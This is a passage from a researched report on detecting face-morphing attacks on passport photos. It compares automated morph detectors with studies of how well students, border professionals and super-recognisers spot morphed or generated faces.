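| Situation | Detector | Equal error rate | False detections at 5% misses | False detections at 1% misses |
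|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | AdaFace alone | 0.20% | 0% | 0% |
| Border | SFDemorpher | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Issuing office | AdaFace alone | 11.9% | 24% | 45% |
| Issuing office | SFDemorpher | 5.3% | 5.5% | 21% |

At the border, the plain recogniser did as well as the new detector and better than every older differential detector in the comparison. This differs from the previous section's result because the threshold is different. When the paper's average similarities for the FEI photos are converted into angles, an honest person's trusted photo is about 28 degrees from their document photo, the impostor's is 63 to 68 degrees from the morph, and the accomplice's is 42 to 50 degrees from it. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, AdaFace's threshold is about 71 degrees, so all three would typically pass. A threshold near 50 degrees would stop nearly every impostor and hardly any honest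 travellers.

This is the best evidence so far for the stricter thresholds discussed earlier. With a recent recogniser and good photos, an honest traveller's photos can match closely enough to allow a stricter threshold. It is unclear how many real travellers have such photos. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers varied brightness, noise, compression and resolution, but did not test ageing. The zeros in the table also come from only 400 genuine comparisons, so they are compatible with an actual false detection rate of up to about 0.75%. NIST's differential test has included webcam pictures with awkward poses and poor backgrounds, which may be one reason its best detectors catch 72% to 90% of morphs instead of nearly all of them.

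Detecting morphs is harder at the issuing office, partly because the morphs in this test put the blended inner face into the accomplice's own head and hair, which left out much of the impostor's appearance. Demorphing helped, increasing the typical angle between the accomplice's trusted photo and the image under comparison from 42–50 degrees to 61–68 and more than halving the equal error rate. But an office that wanted to miss only 1% of these morphs would still have to flag one honest applicant in five.

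SFDemorpher's accuracy also depends on the face recogniser it uses. Replacing AdaFace with ArcFace raised its equal error rate at issuance from 5.3% to 12.3%. Developers can therefore improve it by installing a better recogniser, without retraining the demorphing part.

Reconstructing a face might also help an investigator by providing a picture of the other person in the morph. NIST has added a test of how well programs recover the original faces from a morph. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case where no trusted photo is available, as when someone applies for a first passport.

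### Using several video frames

An automated gate can often record a short video, which gives a differential detector more than one trusted image. *V-MAD* (2024) found that combining several frames made detection more robust to bad lighting, head movement and blur, and that giving more weight to the better frames improved detection further. But the results were "still quite far" from those of an idealised system the paper used as its target.

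Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna told the May 2026 workshop that a competition on video-based detection had drawn 24 valid entries, according to Biometric Update. He called the results promising but wanted more large data sets. *Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which was part of the IJCB biometrics conference.

Video can reduce only some of the errors. Twenty frames of a traveller may include one with open eyes and good light, but if the traveller has aged nine years since the passport photo, every frame shows a face that is nine years older. Extra frames also add no information about the passport photo itself. Video should therefore help most at gates that take poor pictures, and only a little with old passports.

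### Printing and scanning

Printing and scanning morphs barely reduces their ability to fool face recognition systems, but it can make a single-image detector unreliable. In NIST's 2020 tests, most detectors classified nearly all scanned photos as morphs, including the genuine ones. The Bologna detector's miss rate on the kind of morphs it was familiar with rose by 49%, presumably percentage points, which would take it from 5% to more than half.

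Later detectors had the same problem. *Generalized Single-Image-Based Morphing Attack Detection Using Deep Representations from Vision Transformer* (2025) compares eight detectors on digital and printed versions of the same kinds of morph. On the digital versions of one set of landmark morphs, six of the eight had equal error rates below 0.5%. On the printed versions, five of those six had rates of 15% to 25%. The sixth reached only 1.4%, so printing does not always cause a large increase in errors, at least for a familiar kind of morph. Unfamiliar morphs raised error rates more than printing did. On a set of these, three of the detectors that had been almost perfect on the first set had error rates of 43% to 46% even on the digital files, which is little better than guessing.

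Printing and scanning should harm differential detection less, because they preserve the broad shape of a face better than fine traces. When Ismayilov and Spreeuwers simulated printing and scanning, SFDemorpher's equal error rate at issuance rose only from 5.3% to 6.7%. Real printers and scanners might do more damage.

NIST also found that, at a fixed threshold, some detectors raised more false alarms on low-resolution photos and missed more morphs on high-resolution ones. An office that replaced its scanners could therefore change both error rates even if it kept the same detector.

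### Ten morphs among a million photos

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose an agency checks one million photos, ten of which are morphs. The detector that Ngan described, which catches 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%, would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine photos.

It catches about seven of the ten morphs and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 genuine photos. In general, if p is the share of photos that are morphs, s the share of morphs caught and f the false detection rate, then

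share of alarms that are morphs = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

In this example, 0.07% of the alarms would be real morphs, or roughly one in 1,400. Lowering the false detection rate to 0.3% would still leave 3,000 false alarms, even if the detector somehow still caught 72% of the morphs. For half of the alarms to be real, the false detection rate would have to fall to about seven in a million.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that ten of the million photos are morphs. If 1,000 were morphs, the same detector would catch 720 of them, and about one alarm in 15 would be real. An agency cannot estimate the true number of morphs just by counting alarms, because the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 100 from one batch of a million photos to the next, which would hide seven extra alarms. To estimate it, someone has to investigate the flagged photos.

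Having a person review all 10,000 alarms may be feasible. At ten minutes each (another invented figure), the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Recognising the morphs would be harder, because the reviewer would see about 1,400 genuine photos for every morph.

### Where a detector is worth using

Current detectors are more useful for choosing which photos to investigate than for rejecting people automatically. Ngan suggests running them "behind the scenes" at first and checking later whether the flagged photos were morphs. Such a pilot would delay nobody and could begin to show how common morphs are. The agency would also have to check a sample of unflagged photos to learn about the morphs its detector misses.

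Ngan and Grother recommend setting the threshold according to the risk of fraud and the number of cases that staff can review. A passport office with few reviewers might accept a high miss rate to keep false alarms manageable. For remote applications, the office can use a more sensitive setting, because a false alarm only means that the applicant has to have a photo taken in person.

Frontex's limit on false rejections at border gates is already 5%, so an extra 1% of false alarms may be tolerable if those travellers go to a staffed desk. An operator that can't accept the extra false alarms could loosen the recogniser slightly to compensate, but Ngan and Grother warn that this may let in more ordinary impostors. They also suggest that gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photos themselves, which would avoid many false alarms.

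The evidence favours differential detection wherever a trusted photo exists. A first-time applicant usually has no such photo, so the passport office depends on single-image detection, which is weakest against unfamiliar morphs. For a renewal, the office can compare the new photo with earlier ones, although SFDemorpher's results suggest that this will catch fewer morphs than the same comparison at the border.

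An agency would also have to keep up to date any detector that learns from examples. Guido Borghi of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia told the workshop that detectors can learn continually from new data but tend to forget their earlier training, according to Biometric Update. A detector trained on this year's diffusion morphs might start to miss the landmark morphs of 2014, which still fool recognisers. Borghi proposed spreading the training across several sites, with each site deleting its new photos before sharing the updated model. That would ease the privacy problem of pooling passport photos, but each site would still need to identify some new morphs before training its detector on them.

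## Experiments on people who check morphed photos

When a detector flags a photo, a person has to decide whether it really is a morph, and often people check photos without a detector. Researchers have tested people on two tasks that are easy to confuse: face matching, which is deciding whether a photo shows the person in front of them or in another photo, and morph detection, which is deciding whether a photo blends two faces. A good morph looks like the person presenting it, so an examiner who considers only likeness may approve it without questioning whether it is genuine.

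### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People are very good at recognising faces they know, even in old, blurry or badly lit photos, but they make many mistakes with strangers, even when the task is much simpler. David Robertson, a psychologist at the University of Strathclyde, made this comparison at the May 2026 workshop, according to Biometric Update.

The usual explanation for why people match familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones is that they have learned how a familiar face varies. Someone who has seen a friend laughing, tired and ten years younger knows which differences between two pictures don't matter. A passport officer looking at a stranger cannot tell whether a wider nose in one picture comes from the camera lens or means that the picture shows someone else.

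*Face morphing attacks: Investigating detection with humans and computers* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) cites three live experiments in which people who compared strangers with photos were right 67% to 83% of the time. Job experience doesn't seem to help much. In a 2014 experiment by White and colleagues, passport officers matched unfamiliar faces no better than untrained students did. The photos were ordinary, not morphed.

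Familiarity also affects how people see a morph. *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017) describes older research in which one familiar face gradually turned into another. Viewers saw one person up to a certain point, then the other. Viewers who know neither face may not see such a boundary, so an even blend can look like a plausible photo of whoever presents it. A close friend of the accomplice might object to the photo at once, but a passport officer normally knows neither person.

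### Matching faces without a warning

In the 2017 study, 28 students at the University of York acted as passport officers. Each judged 49 pairs of pictures, a large photo of a "traveller" and a small photo in a passport frame. The passport photo showed the traveller, somebody else, or a landmark morph of the two in one of five proportions. Nobody had told the students about morphs. They accepted 68% of the 50/50 morphs, compared with 91% of the genuine photos and 8% of the photos of somebody else. They accepted morphs that were 70% traveller about as often as genuine photos, so an officer who doesn't suspect morphing is unlikely to reject a blend weighted towards the traveller.

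Robertson and colleagues had not retouched these morphs, and many had a ghostly second outline. The students may have overlooked the outline, or noticed something odd and accepted the photo anyway because it looked enough like the traveller.

Kramer's team at the University of Lincoln ran the task outside the laboratory. They photographed 48 students, paired those who looked roughly alike, blended each pair's photos equally and retouched the results by hand. A few weeks later, 47 of the students approached 1,410 strangers on campus, showed each one a single passport-sized print and asked whether it was a photo of the student holding it. The strangers accepted 83% of the genuine photos, 49% of the morphs and 16% of the photos of the other student in the pair.

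Results varied widely around the 49% average. Some students got every stranger to accept their morph and others got none, although only ten strangers judged each student's morph. In 18 of the 19 pairs where both people presented the same morph, it worked better for one than for the other. The better-matched person in each pair succeeded 62% of the time on average, which implies about 36% for the other. If a pair had these rates and the two checks were independent, the morph would get both people through about 22% of the time. The rate at which both people get through is the fairest human counterpart to an MMPMR, but most experiments on people don't measure it. The 2017 study, for example, compared each morph with only one of its two contributors.

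The campus figure may be lower than it would be for a planned attack, because Kramer and colleagues had to find pairs among 48 students. But the strangers saw a live face and exchanged a few words with the person, which may have given them more information than a second photo would.

Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned computer editing or something similar when asked whether there was any reason not to accept the picture as an ID photo. Another 14 said the face or hairline looked strange.

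### What a warning changes

Robertson and colleagues repeated their 2017 experiment with 42 other students. This time they explained morphing, showed an example, told the students to look for traces such as the ghostly outline of another face, and added "morph" as a possible answer. Acceptance of even blends fell from 68% to 21%. The warning, the tips and the extra answer were all introduced at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The warned students also spotted even blends more easily than uneven ones.

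Robertson's own summary in May 2026 was much more pessimistic. Biometric Update reports him as saying that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of even blends, and that making people aware of morphs improved this by only 10 percent. The first figure matches the 2017 experiment, but the published fall in acceptance was 47 percentage points. A 10 percent improvement would have lowered acceptance only to about 58% if it meant percentage points, or to about 61% if it meant a tenth of the original rate.

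Robertson may have had another study in mind, or somebody may have mixed up the figures. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, describe the same 2017 result as a fall in errors from 32% to 21%. They seem to have mistaken the share of morphs that the unwarned students rejected for the share they accepted, which would make the improvement look like about 10 points. The 2017 paper's own figures are more reliable, but they apply to students looking at unretouched morphs.

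A year later, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting morphed passport photos*, tested 80 members of the public on morph detection alone. Participants looked at sets of ten passport-sized photos, half of them landmark morphs, and picked the ones that looked digitally manipulated. Before learning what morphs were, they picked 48% of the morphs and about 25% of the genuine photos. The researchers call this chance level, but people guessing at random would have picked both kinds equally often.

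All the participants then read the tips about ghostly outlines. Half of them also practised on 20 pairs of photos, each with one morph, and learned the right answer after every pair. People who only read the tips then caught 71% of the morphs, and those who also practised caught 79%. False detections fell to 7% in both groups. Practice improved on the tips only for people who had started badly.

These gains probably depended on flaws in the pictures. When Kramer and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment with 80 new participants and retouched morphs, neither tips nor practice helped, even though the researchers had rewritten the tips to suit the new images. During practice, participants picked the morph out of a pair 51% of the time, compared with 89% in 2018, and they did not improve. In a separate test, 40 people judged one photo at a time. The half who read the tips first were right 57%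 of the time, and the others 54%. With only 20 people in each group, the true benefit of the tips could be anything from slightly negative to about ten percentage points.

In *Perceptual and computational detection of face morphing*, Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2021) recruited 100 people online and tested them on both matching and morph detection, using high-quality morphs of people of different sexes, races and ages. *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect* (Flack, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports that their accuracy at morph detection was 54% and rose to 60% after training. Godage and colleagues give 58.3% and 59.2% for the same study, perhaps because they took their figures from the matching task. Either way, training helped far less in this study than it had for people who could look for a ghostly outline.

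### Officers, border guards and face examiners

Scores from students and members of the public can't replace scores from people who check passports for a living. In a 2016 study, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni tested 44 border guards and 543 other people. Participants missed most of the morphs, and Kramer and colleagues note that the guards did no better than university students and employees.

Godage and colleagues describe two later studies with conflicting results. In a 2020 web experiment by Makrushin and colleagues, experienced people caught 63% of morphs from a single photo and inexperienced people caught 66%. In a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, 14 people who knew morphing very well were right 97% of the time, while 42 novices were right 79% of the time. But five out of six photos in that test were morphs, so anyone who called every photo a morph would have scored 83%.

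Godage and colleagues ran the largest study of professionals, recruiting staff through government agencies in more than 40 countries. In one test, 469 professionals and 103 students compared a trusted photo with a suspect one. In the other, 410 professionals judged single photos. The morphs were even blends of people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, some retouched, and participants saw both digital and printed-and-scanned versions. Many of the trusted photos came from a real automated border gate. Participants could zoom in, take breaks and work at their own pace.

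The study's detailed lists of trials show 400 pairs of images, of which 384 contained a morph and 16 did not. Half of the 384 morphs appeared beside a gate photo and half beside a studio portrait. The lists also show 180 single images, made up of 120 morphs and 60 genuine photos. The abstract instead describes 400 gate photos and a separate set of 180 morphs. The mix of morphs and genuine photos matters because the reported scores appear to be plain percentages of correct answers, although the paper defines accuracy as the average of the success rates on morphs and on genuine photos.

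| Group | Correct, two photos | Correct, single photo |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 56.9% | not tested |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| ID experts at embassies, police districts and ID offices | 63.1% | 57.2% |
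| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Somebody who always answers "morph" | 96% | 66.7% |

The bottom row is a calculation from the numbers of trials, not a group in the study. No professional group's average reached that value in either test.

Face comparison experts, who compare faces by hand in central units, had the highest average in both tests. Twelve of the 44 scored above 90% on pairs, but the weakest scored 24%. Of the people in this study, the 150 case handlers do the work closest to approving passport photos. Eleven of them scored above 90%, and about a quarter scored below 50%. Scores varied much more within each job than between jobs.

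Face comparison experts are probably better at spotting morphs, but their higher scores don't prove it. The test contained so many morphs that a group that was merely more suspicious would also have scored higher. The professionals' lead over the students could have the same explanation. The figures for border guards are especially doubtful because the paper's table gives the same two averages for them and for a miscellaneous group of "others", so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

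Long training or experience made no consistent difference. On pairs of photos, people with more than five years of training in face comparison scored 62.5%, about the same as people with none. The group with six to twelve months of training scored highest, but it contained only 30 people. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for spotting morphs by eye. The subject usually takes up only a small part of a course on documents or faces, so years of training may include very little practice on morphs.

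Norwegian SciTech News' *Super-recognizers* (2025) reports that professional border control officers accepted nearly a third of morphs in a 2022 study, apparently this one. Only 30 of the 469 professionals in the two-photo test were border guards, and observers in that test missed 35% to 39% of the morphs on average, according to the detailed results.

Retouching made almost no difference here, although it had seemed very important in the experiments on the public. On single digital photos, the professionals caught 62% of the unretouched morphs and 61% of the retouched ones. On digital pairs, observers caught 61% of the unretouched morphs and 65% of the retouched ones. The unretouched morphs may already have been cleaner than those of 2018, or the observers may have relied on something other than ghostly outlines. Retouching is still a likely reason for Kramer's poor results, but this finding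 makes it less certain.

### From test scores to a passport office

A percentage of correct answers mixes up two things: how well people can tell morphs from genuine photos, and how readily they call a photo a morph. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of morphs flagged) − z(share of genuine photos flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve (0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%). Anyone who flags morphs and genuine photos equally often has a d′ of 0, however suspicious or trusting they are.

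If d′ stays the same when people become more cautious, it also gives an estimate of how many morphs they would catch with fewer false detections. The last column below shows this estimate for a false detection rate of 1%. At that rate, a leading differential detector in NIST's tests caught about 72% of morphs.

| Test | Morphs flagged | Genuine photos flagged | d′ | Morphs caught at 1% false detections (estimate) |
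|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2018, unretouched morphs, after tips and practice | 79% | 7% | 2.3 | 48% |
| Public, 2019, single retouched photos, with tips | 59% | 45% | 0.4 | 2% |
| Public, 2019, live face beside the photo, with tips | 64% | 36% | 0.7 | 5% |
| Professionals, 2022, single digital photos | 61% | 45% | 0.4 | 3% |
| Professionals, 2022, single printed and scanned photos | 68% | 60% | 0.2 | 2% |
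| Mainly professionals, 2022, digital pairs | 63% | 37% | 0.7 | 5% |

These figures are rough because they assume bell-shaped distributions and come from group averages, which hide the few people who do far better. But they put the professionals of 2022 close to the public of 2019, which is hard to see from the raw percentages.

They also show that an average examiner's suspicion would be of little use in practice. The invented office from earlier receives 10,000 applications and ten morphs a day. Examiners who flagged photos as often as the professionals did on single digital images would stop about 4,500 honest applicants and catch six morphs. Even the trained participants of 2018, who had easier pictures, would stop 700 and catch eight. No office could work like that, so its staff would have to flag far fewer photos, and the last column better indicates what they would then catch.

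A second view of the face seems to help people spot morphs. In both the 2019 and 2022 experiments, d′ was about 0.7 when people could compare the photo with a live face or trusted photo, and 0.4 or less when they couldn't. This comparison is imperfect because the single photos came from different collections. Some of the 2019 portraits for the live test also had uneven lighting, which may have made the morphs look more artificial.

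### Practice, partners and natural ability

The professionals improved as they worked through the 400 pairs. Their average score rose from 57.5% in the first hundred to 63%, 66% and 69.5% in the next three. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that examiners would benefit from practising on many examples. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate, who worked on the study, told Norwegian SciTech News that participants had got better simply by taking part in the experiments.

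Participants may have improved because they learned that "morph" was usually the right answer, rather than because they got better at spotting morphs. The website showed them their scores after each hundred pairs, and 96% of the pairs contained a morph. Since only about four pairs in each hundred were genuine, most of the 12-point rise must have come from people correctly identifying more morphs. To show that skill improved, the study would also need to report that participants did not mistake more genuine pairs for morphs. Godage and colleagues acknowledge that the regular scores may have biased this result, and they found no similar improvement on single photos.

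Practice without feedback did not improve accuracy in an online experiment by Flack and colleagues, in which 72 people judged three rounds of single photos from Kramer's retouched set. Their accuracy was 60% in the first round and 57% in the other two. In the main experiment, participants judged one round alone, discussed the next with a partner and did the last alone again. They were more accurate in pairs, and the weaker partner kept some of the benefit afterwards. Pairing needs no new software, so an office could try it immediately, but it takes up two people's time for every photo.

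Robertson's preferred solution is to choose super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and compare faces. They make up about 2% of the population, according to an estimate in Norwegian SciTech News. Biometric Update reports that Robertson told the workshop they should be at the front of the line.

The direct evidence comes from two tests of 60 photo pairs each. *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces?* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared 89 super-recognisers with 92 people of typical ability and found that the super-recognisers did better on both tests. *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces* (Davis, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the advantage and ruled out that super-recognisers were more accurate only because they took longer. But only 22 of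 the 45 manipulated photos in the two tests were morphs. The rest were retouched portraits or face swaps, so the advantage on morphs could be smaller or larger than the advantage on the tests as a whole.

Skill at identifying faces only partly predicts skill at spotting morphs. Davis and colleagues found that face identification tests, people's ratings of their own ability and their response times together explained a little over 20% of the variation in how well participants detected manipulated photos. In the 2017 study by Robertson and colleagues, some students matched ordinary faces perfectly but were very poor at spotting morphs. Students who were better at noticing that two ordinary photos showed different people tended to spot more morphs (a correlation of 0.36), but their skill at confirming that two photos showed the same person did not predict how many they spotted. The 2018 study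 by Robertson and colleagues found a similar link among people who had received only tips, but no reliable link among those who had also practised.

Individual scores in such experiments are also noisy. Students in the 2017 study caught between 14% and 100% of the even blends, but each saw only seven, so the lowest score means catching one. An agency that wanted to select staff this way would need a much longer test.

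It would probably also be best to choose examiners by testing them on manipulated photos. In *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) analysed the same two tests with a larger group of 787 people, only 4% of whom used face analysis at work. The top 5% of participants on one test always beat the overall average on the other, in one case by more than 8.5 percentage points. Choosing people by how good they said they were with faces worked less well.

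Løvåsdal sees super-recognisers mainly as mentors. Eye-tracking has begun to show which areas of a face they look at, and she hopes that understanding what they do there will improve training for everyone else. Her hope is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary examiners can learn to do what super-recognisers do.

People can also help an algorithm without judging every photo. Ibsen and colleagues tested consulting people only when a differential detector was unsure, setting the cut-offs so that this would happen for about a fifth of the photos. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the detector alone 75%. Averaging the two judgements in the uncertain cases raised accuracy to 79% on one test and 80% on the other. Checking those cases would still be a lot of work for an office that receives thousands of applications a day.

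### Differences between the laboratory and the job

The most important difference is how rare morphs are. In these experiments, between 25% and 96% of the photos were manipulated, whereas a real officer may go months or years without seeing a morph. Research on other searches, such as checking luggage X-rays, has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of morphs, officers will miss more of them than the participants did.

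Manipulated photos appeared in 50% of the pairs in one of the two tests analysed by Ibsen and colleagues and 25% in the other. Judging by their figures, people caught 74% of the manipulated photos in the first test and 85% in the second, while flagging over 40% of the genuine ones in both. The expected fall in detection did not appear, but the tests used different pictures, and one in four is still far above any plausible rate at a passport office. The instructions also told participants that "the system" had flagged each suspect photo for inspection, so the tests are a better model of reviewing a detector's alarms than of approving routine applications.

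In the same tests, each pair of photos stayed on the screen for 15 seconds. The strangers on Kramer's campus and the professionals in 2022 had no time limit and still did poorly, so examiners facing a queue of travellers would be unlikely to do better.

The second photo in an experiment is usually better than the one an officer would have. For the 2017 pairs, two cameras photographed each person on the same day, and Kramer's students presented photos three to five weeks old. At a renewal, the earlier passport photo may be ten years old, and unfamiliar faces get harder to match as the gap between photos grows. But an officer at a counter has the advantage of seeing the applicant in person.

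It is unclear whether magnification helps examiners detect morphs. The experiments of 2017 to 2019 mostly used passport-sized pictures, which hide fine flaws. In 2022, professionals could enlarge each single photo to fill the screen, but their d′ was no higher than that of the public in 2019. None of these studies compared the same examiners with and without magnification, so it may still help people who have learned what to look for.

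Incentives could make people perform better or worse in experiments than they would at work. The York students received course credit or a small payment, and nothing happened to anyone who let a morph through. Professionals who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, or they may try less because the case isn't real, as Godage and colleagues acknowledge. At work, an officer who wrongly accuses an honest applicant is likely to hear about it straight away, while one who approves a morph will probably never find out. That gives officers a reason to approve doubtful photos and leaves them without the feedback that training experiments provide.

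## Whether people would notice the best generated morphs

Professionals in the largest study caught roughly six in ten morphs, each an equal blend of two photographs. Newer generators leave fewer of the flaws that people look for. In 2019, Andrews and colleagues were not confident that experts would still reject morphs from generators better than their own.

They never showed the images to examiners, so their belief that experts would reject their morphs was untested. The images were also easy to reject because they had visible flaws and were only 128 pixels square, and some combined a man and a woman. Elsewhere the paper says that morphs had already deceived human experts, but the 2018 experiment it cites, by Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, tested members of the public.

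The worry about better generators assumes that a morph closer to the ideal would also look more convincing. Later results give little support to one reason for thinking so, which is Andrews and colleagues' speculation that visible flaws might push a morph's embedding away from the midpoint, so that removing them would help fool both people and software. On the closed commercial product that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues attacked, for example, landmark morphs with ghostly edges worked more often than the cleaner version.

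### Ideal for a recogniser, ideal for a person

An image is ideal for a recogniser if its embedding lies midway between two others. Nobody has a comparable map of how people see faces, so researchers could define a human-ideal morph only by its results. Let A be the share of passport officers who would approve an image as a photo of the accomplice, and B the share of border guards who would accept it as a photo of the impostor. If the two checks are independent, the chance of getting past both people is

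A × B,

and the human-ideal morph is the image that makes this product largest. An image can be ideal for a recogniser and still have a B close to zero.

Kelly and colleagues designed their morphs to look like one person, such as the accomplice, while the recogniser matches them to both the accomplice and the impostor. A passport officer would see the accomplice with what looks like an ordinary photo of them. An automated gate would accept the impostor, but a border guard would be comparing the impostor with a photo that looks like somebody else. Kelly and colleagues did not test this on people, and their images were 112 pixels square, smaller than the 413 by 531 pixels of EU passport images.

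With an even morph that resembles both people, the officer at the counter has more reason to object, because the photo looks less like the applicant, but the border guard has less reason to.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. For people, it uses the acceptance rates from the campus experiment by Kramer and colleagues: 83% for genuine photos, 49% for even morphs and 16% for photos of the other student. It assumes that people would accept a one-sided morph as often as a genuine photo when the accomplice presents it, and as often as a photo of someone else when the impostor does. For the gates, it uses the success rates that Kelly and colleagues measured for their improved morphs and for landmark morphs.

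| Checks the attack has to pass | One-sided morph | Even morph |
|---|---|---|
| Officer at the counter, guard at the border | 13% | 22% |
| Officer at the counter, gate with an unfamiliar recogniser | 36% to 51% | 31% to 53% |
| Officer at the counter, gate with a recogniser the attackers have | 83% | 48% to 60% |

The figures for evenly balanced morphs at gates are ranges partly because most morphs resemble one contributor more than the other. The calculation combines two unrelated studies, so only the large differences are meaningful. A one-sided morph works best where no human looks at the traveller, and a guard would stop most impostors who used one. A country that replaces guards with gates therefore loses its best defence against this kind of morph, unless the gates have differential detectors.

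A third possibility is that the morph doesn't closely resemble either person, which could happen when a network generates a face from the midpoint embedding alone. The officer at the counter would then be the main obstacle to the attack.

### Tests on generated morphs

*MIPGAN* (2020), which introduced the GAN method of that name, contains the most informative test of people on generated morphs. Its web-based experiment used 90 digital images of 90 different people: 15 genuine photos, 30 landmark morphs made by two methods and 45 GAN morphs made by three. Fourteen experienced observers and 42 inexperienced ones judged each image on its own. The experienced observers were morph-detection researchers and identity experts from border control.

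| | Experienced | Inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| All images judged correctly | 88% | 64% |
| Genuine photos judged correctly | 97% or 90% | 79% |
| Morphs caught (calculated) | 86% or 88% | 61% |
| d′ (calculated) | 3.0 or 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Morphs caught at 1% false detections (estimate) | 75% or 55% | 11% |

The experienced column has two values in most rows because the paper gives two different scores for the same group on genuine photos. Godage and colleagues attribute the overall scores of 97% and 79% mentioned earlier to Zhang and colleagues, but these are this paper's scores on genuine photos alone.

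With either value, the experienced observers did far better than the professionals in the 2022 study, whose d′ on single digital photos was about 0.4. They were also better at spotting GAN morphs than retouched landmark morphs, catching about 90% of two of the GAN types and 81% of the retouched ones. Inexperienced observers found landmark morphs slightly easier to spot than GAN morphs. This suggests that people can learn what a particular generator's pictures look like, and that being synthetic doesn't make a morph easier to spot for people who haven't learned this.

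It is doubtful how far this extends to passport officers. The paper doesn't separate the border experts from the researchers, some of whom probably look at GAN morphs every week. The photos came from FRGC, a collection well known in the field, so a researcher might have recognised some of the genuine ones. The morphs also weren't near-ideal. MIPGAN morphs matched both people about 94% of the time on ArcFace, which was used to guide their generation, but only 57% to 63% of the time on a commercial product from Neurotechnology.

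Having a trusted photo for comparison helped inexperienced observers more than experienced ones. In a smaller test with pairs of images, five experienced observers were right 86% of the time and ten inexperienced ones 81%. The experienced group caught only 72% of the retouched landmark morphs, down from 81% with single images. The paper suggests that they paid less attention to small flaws when they had two faces to compare. That habit would be worrying in a border guard, but with only five people the drop could easily be chance.

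Observers showed much less skill in other experiments. In *3D Face Morphing Attacks* (2022), 36 observers, some experienced with morphs, caught 58% of ordinary two-dimensional morphs and judged 56% of the genuine photos correctly, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. They did no better than guessing on three-dimensional face models, which they could rotate. Observers with advanced experience of morphing scored highest, but average accuracy never exceeded about 63%.

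*Deep Composite Face Image Attacks* (2022) describes a test of whether observers could spot composites, which combine regions of different generated faces. They often could, because the two sides of the face did not match. But they judged only 46% of the unaltered faces correctly, so part of their success came from calling most faces manipulated. The unaltered faces were also synthetic, which gave observers some reason for suspicion. A morph made as one continuous face would lack the clue of mismatched sides.

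The published evidence on whether people would notice diffusion morphs consists mostly of developers' impressions. *MorDIFF* (2023), which introduced one of the first diffusion methods, describes shadows and blending marks in landmark morphs and streaks in GAN morphs. It calls studies of human observers "necessary" and says its developers planned one. *Hierarchical Generative Network for Face Morphing Attacks* (2024) describes strange marks in the hair of MorDIFF images and red spots on some faces, though it promotes a rival method. Biometric Update reported that Kiran Raja told a workshop in May 2026 that diffusion models can produce morphs without the flaws of landmark and GAN methods.

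No known published experiment has tested trained examiners on near-ideal morphs, whether made by inversion or diffusion, so the doubt raised in 2019 about human experts remains unresolved. Tests on GAN morphs show that some specialists can spot morphs from a generator they know, but they provide little evidence on whether a case handler would spot morphs from an unfamiliar one.

### Evidence from synthetic faces

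Indirect evidence comes from experiments in which participants judge whether a portrait shows a real person or a wholly synthetic face. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes two earlier studies of super-recognisers. On deepfake videos, they were no more accurate than other people. On photos made by StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, they did better than both chance and a control group, and they tended to be more confident when they were right. The same paper reports that attempts to train people to spot synthetic images have had mixed success.

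PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* reports that super-recognisers spot GAN faces partly by noticing that they look unusually average. Ordinary participants missed this clue and wrongly assumed that older-looking faces were real. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers made them more accurate, but pooling eight ordinary people's answers did not, probably because pooling cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person but keeps those that everybody shares. An office that showed each doubtful photo to several untrained officers might gain nothing if they all looked for the same wrong clue.

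Averageness could also help with some morphs. In a common psychological model, each face is a point in a space with the average face at the centre, and more distinctive faces lie further out. If two people are equally distinctive, at distance r from the centre in perpendicular directions, the face halfway between them lies at

r / √2 ≈ 0.71r.

An even blend should therefore look more ordinary than either contributor. But a recogniser's ideal morph is a midpoint scaled back to length one, so it lies as far from the centre of the recogniser's sphere as any genuine embedding. A generator that starts from it won't necessarily produce an especially average face, and a one-sided morph can keep everything distinctive about the accomplice. This is inferred from two simplified models, not measured. Many honest applicants also have average faces, so using averageness as a clue would produce false alarms.

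Results on synthetic faces are relevant to morph detection because both tasks involve noticing that something is wrong with a picture. But participants never have to compare the picture with a person, so the results are almost no evidence of how well people match faces. Matching matters because a morph is dangerous when two real people resemble it. Somebody who never mistakes a synthetic face for a photograph could still approve a blurry scanned morph that looks like the applicant. Noticing that a traveller's nose differs from the one in the picture also doesn't require being good at spotting synthetic faces.

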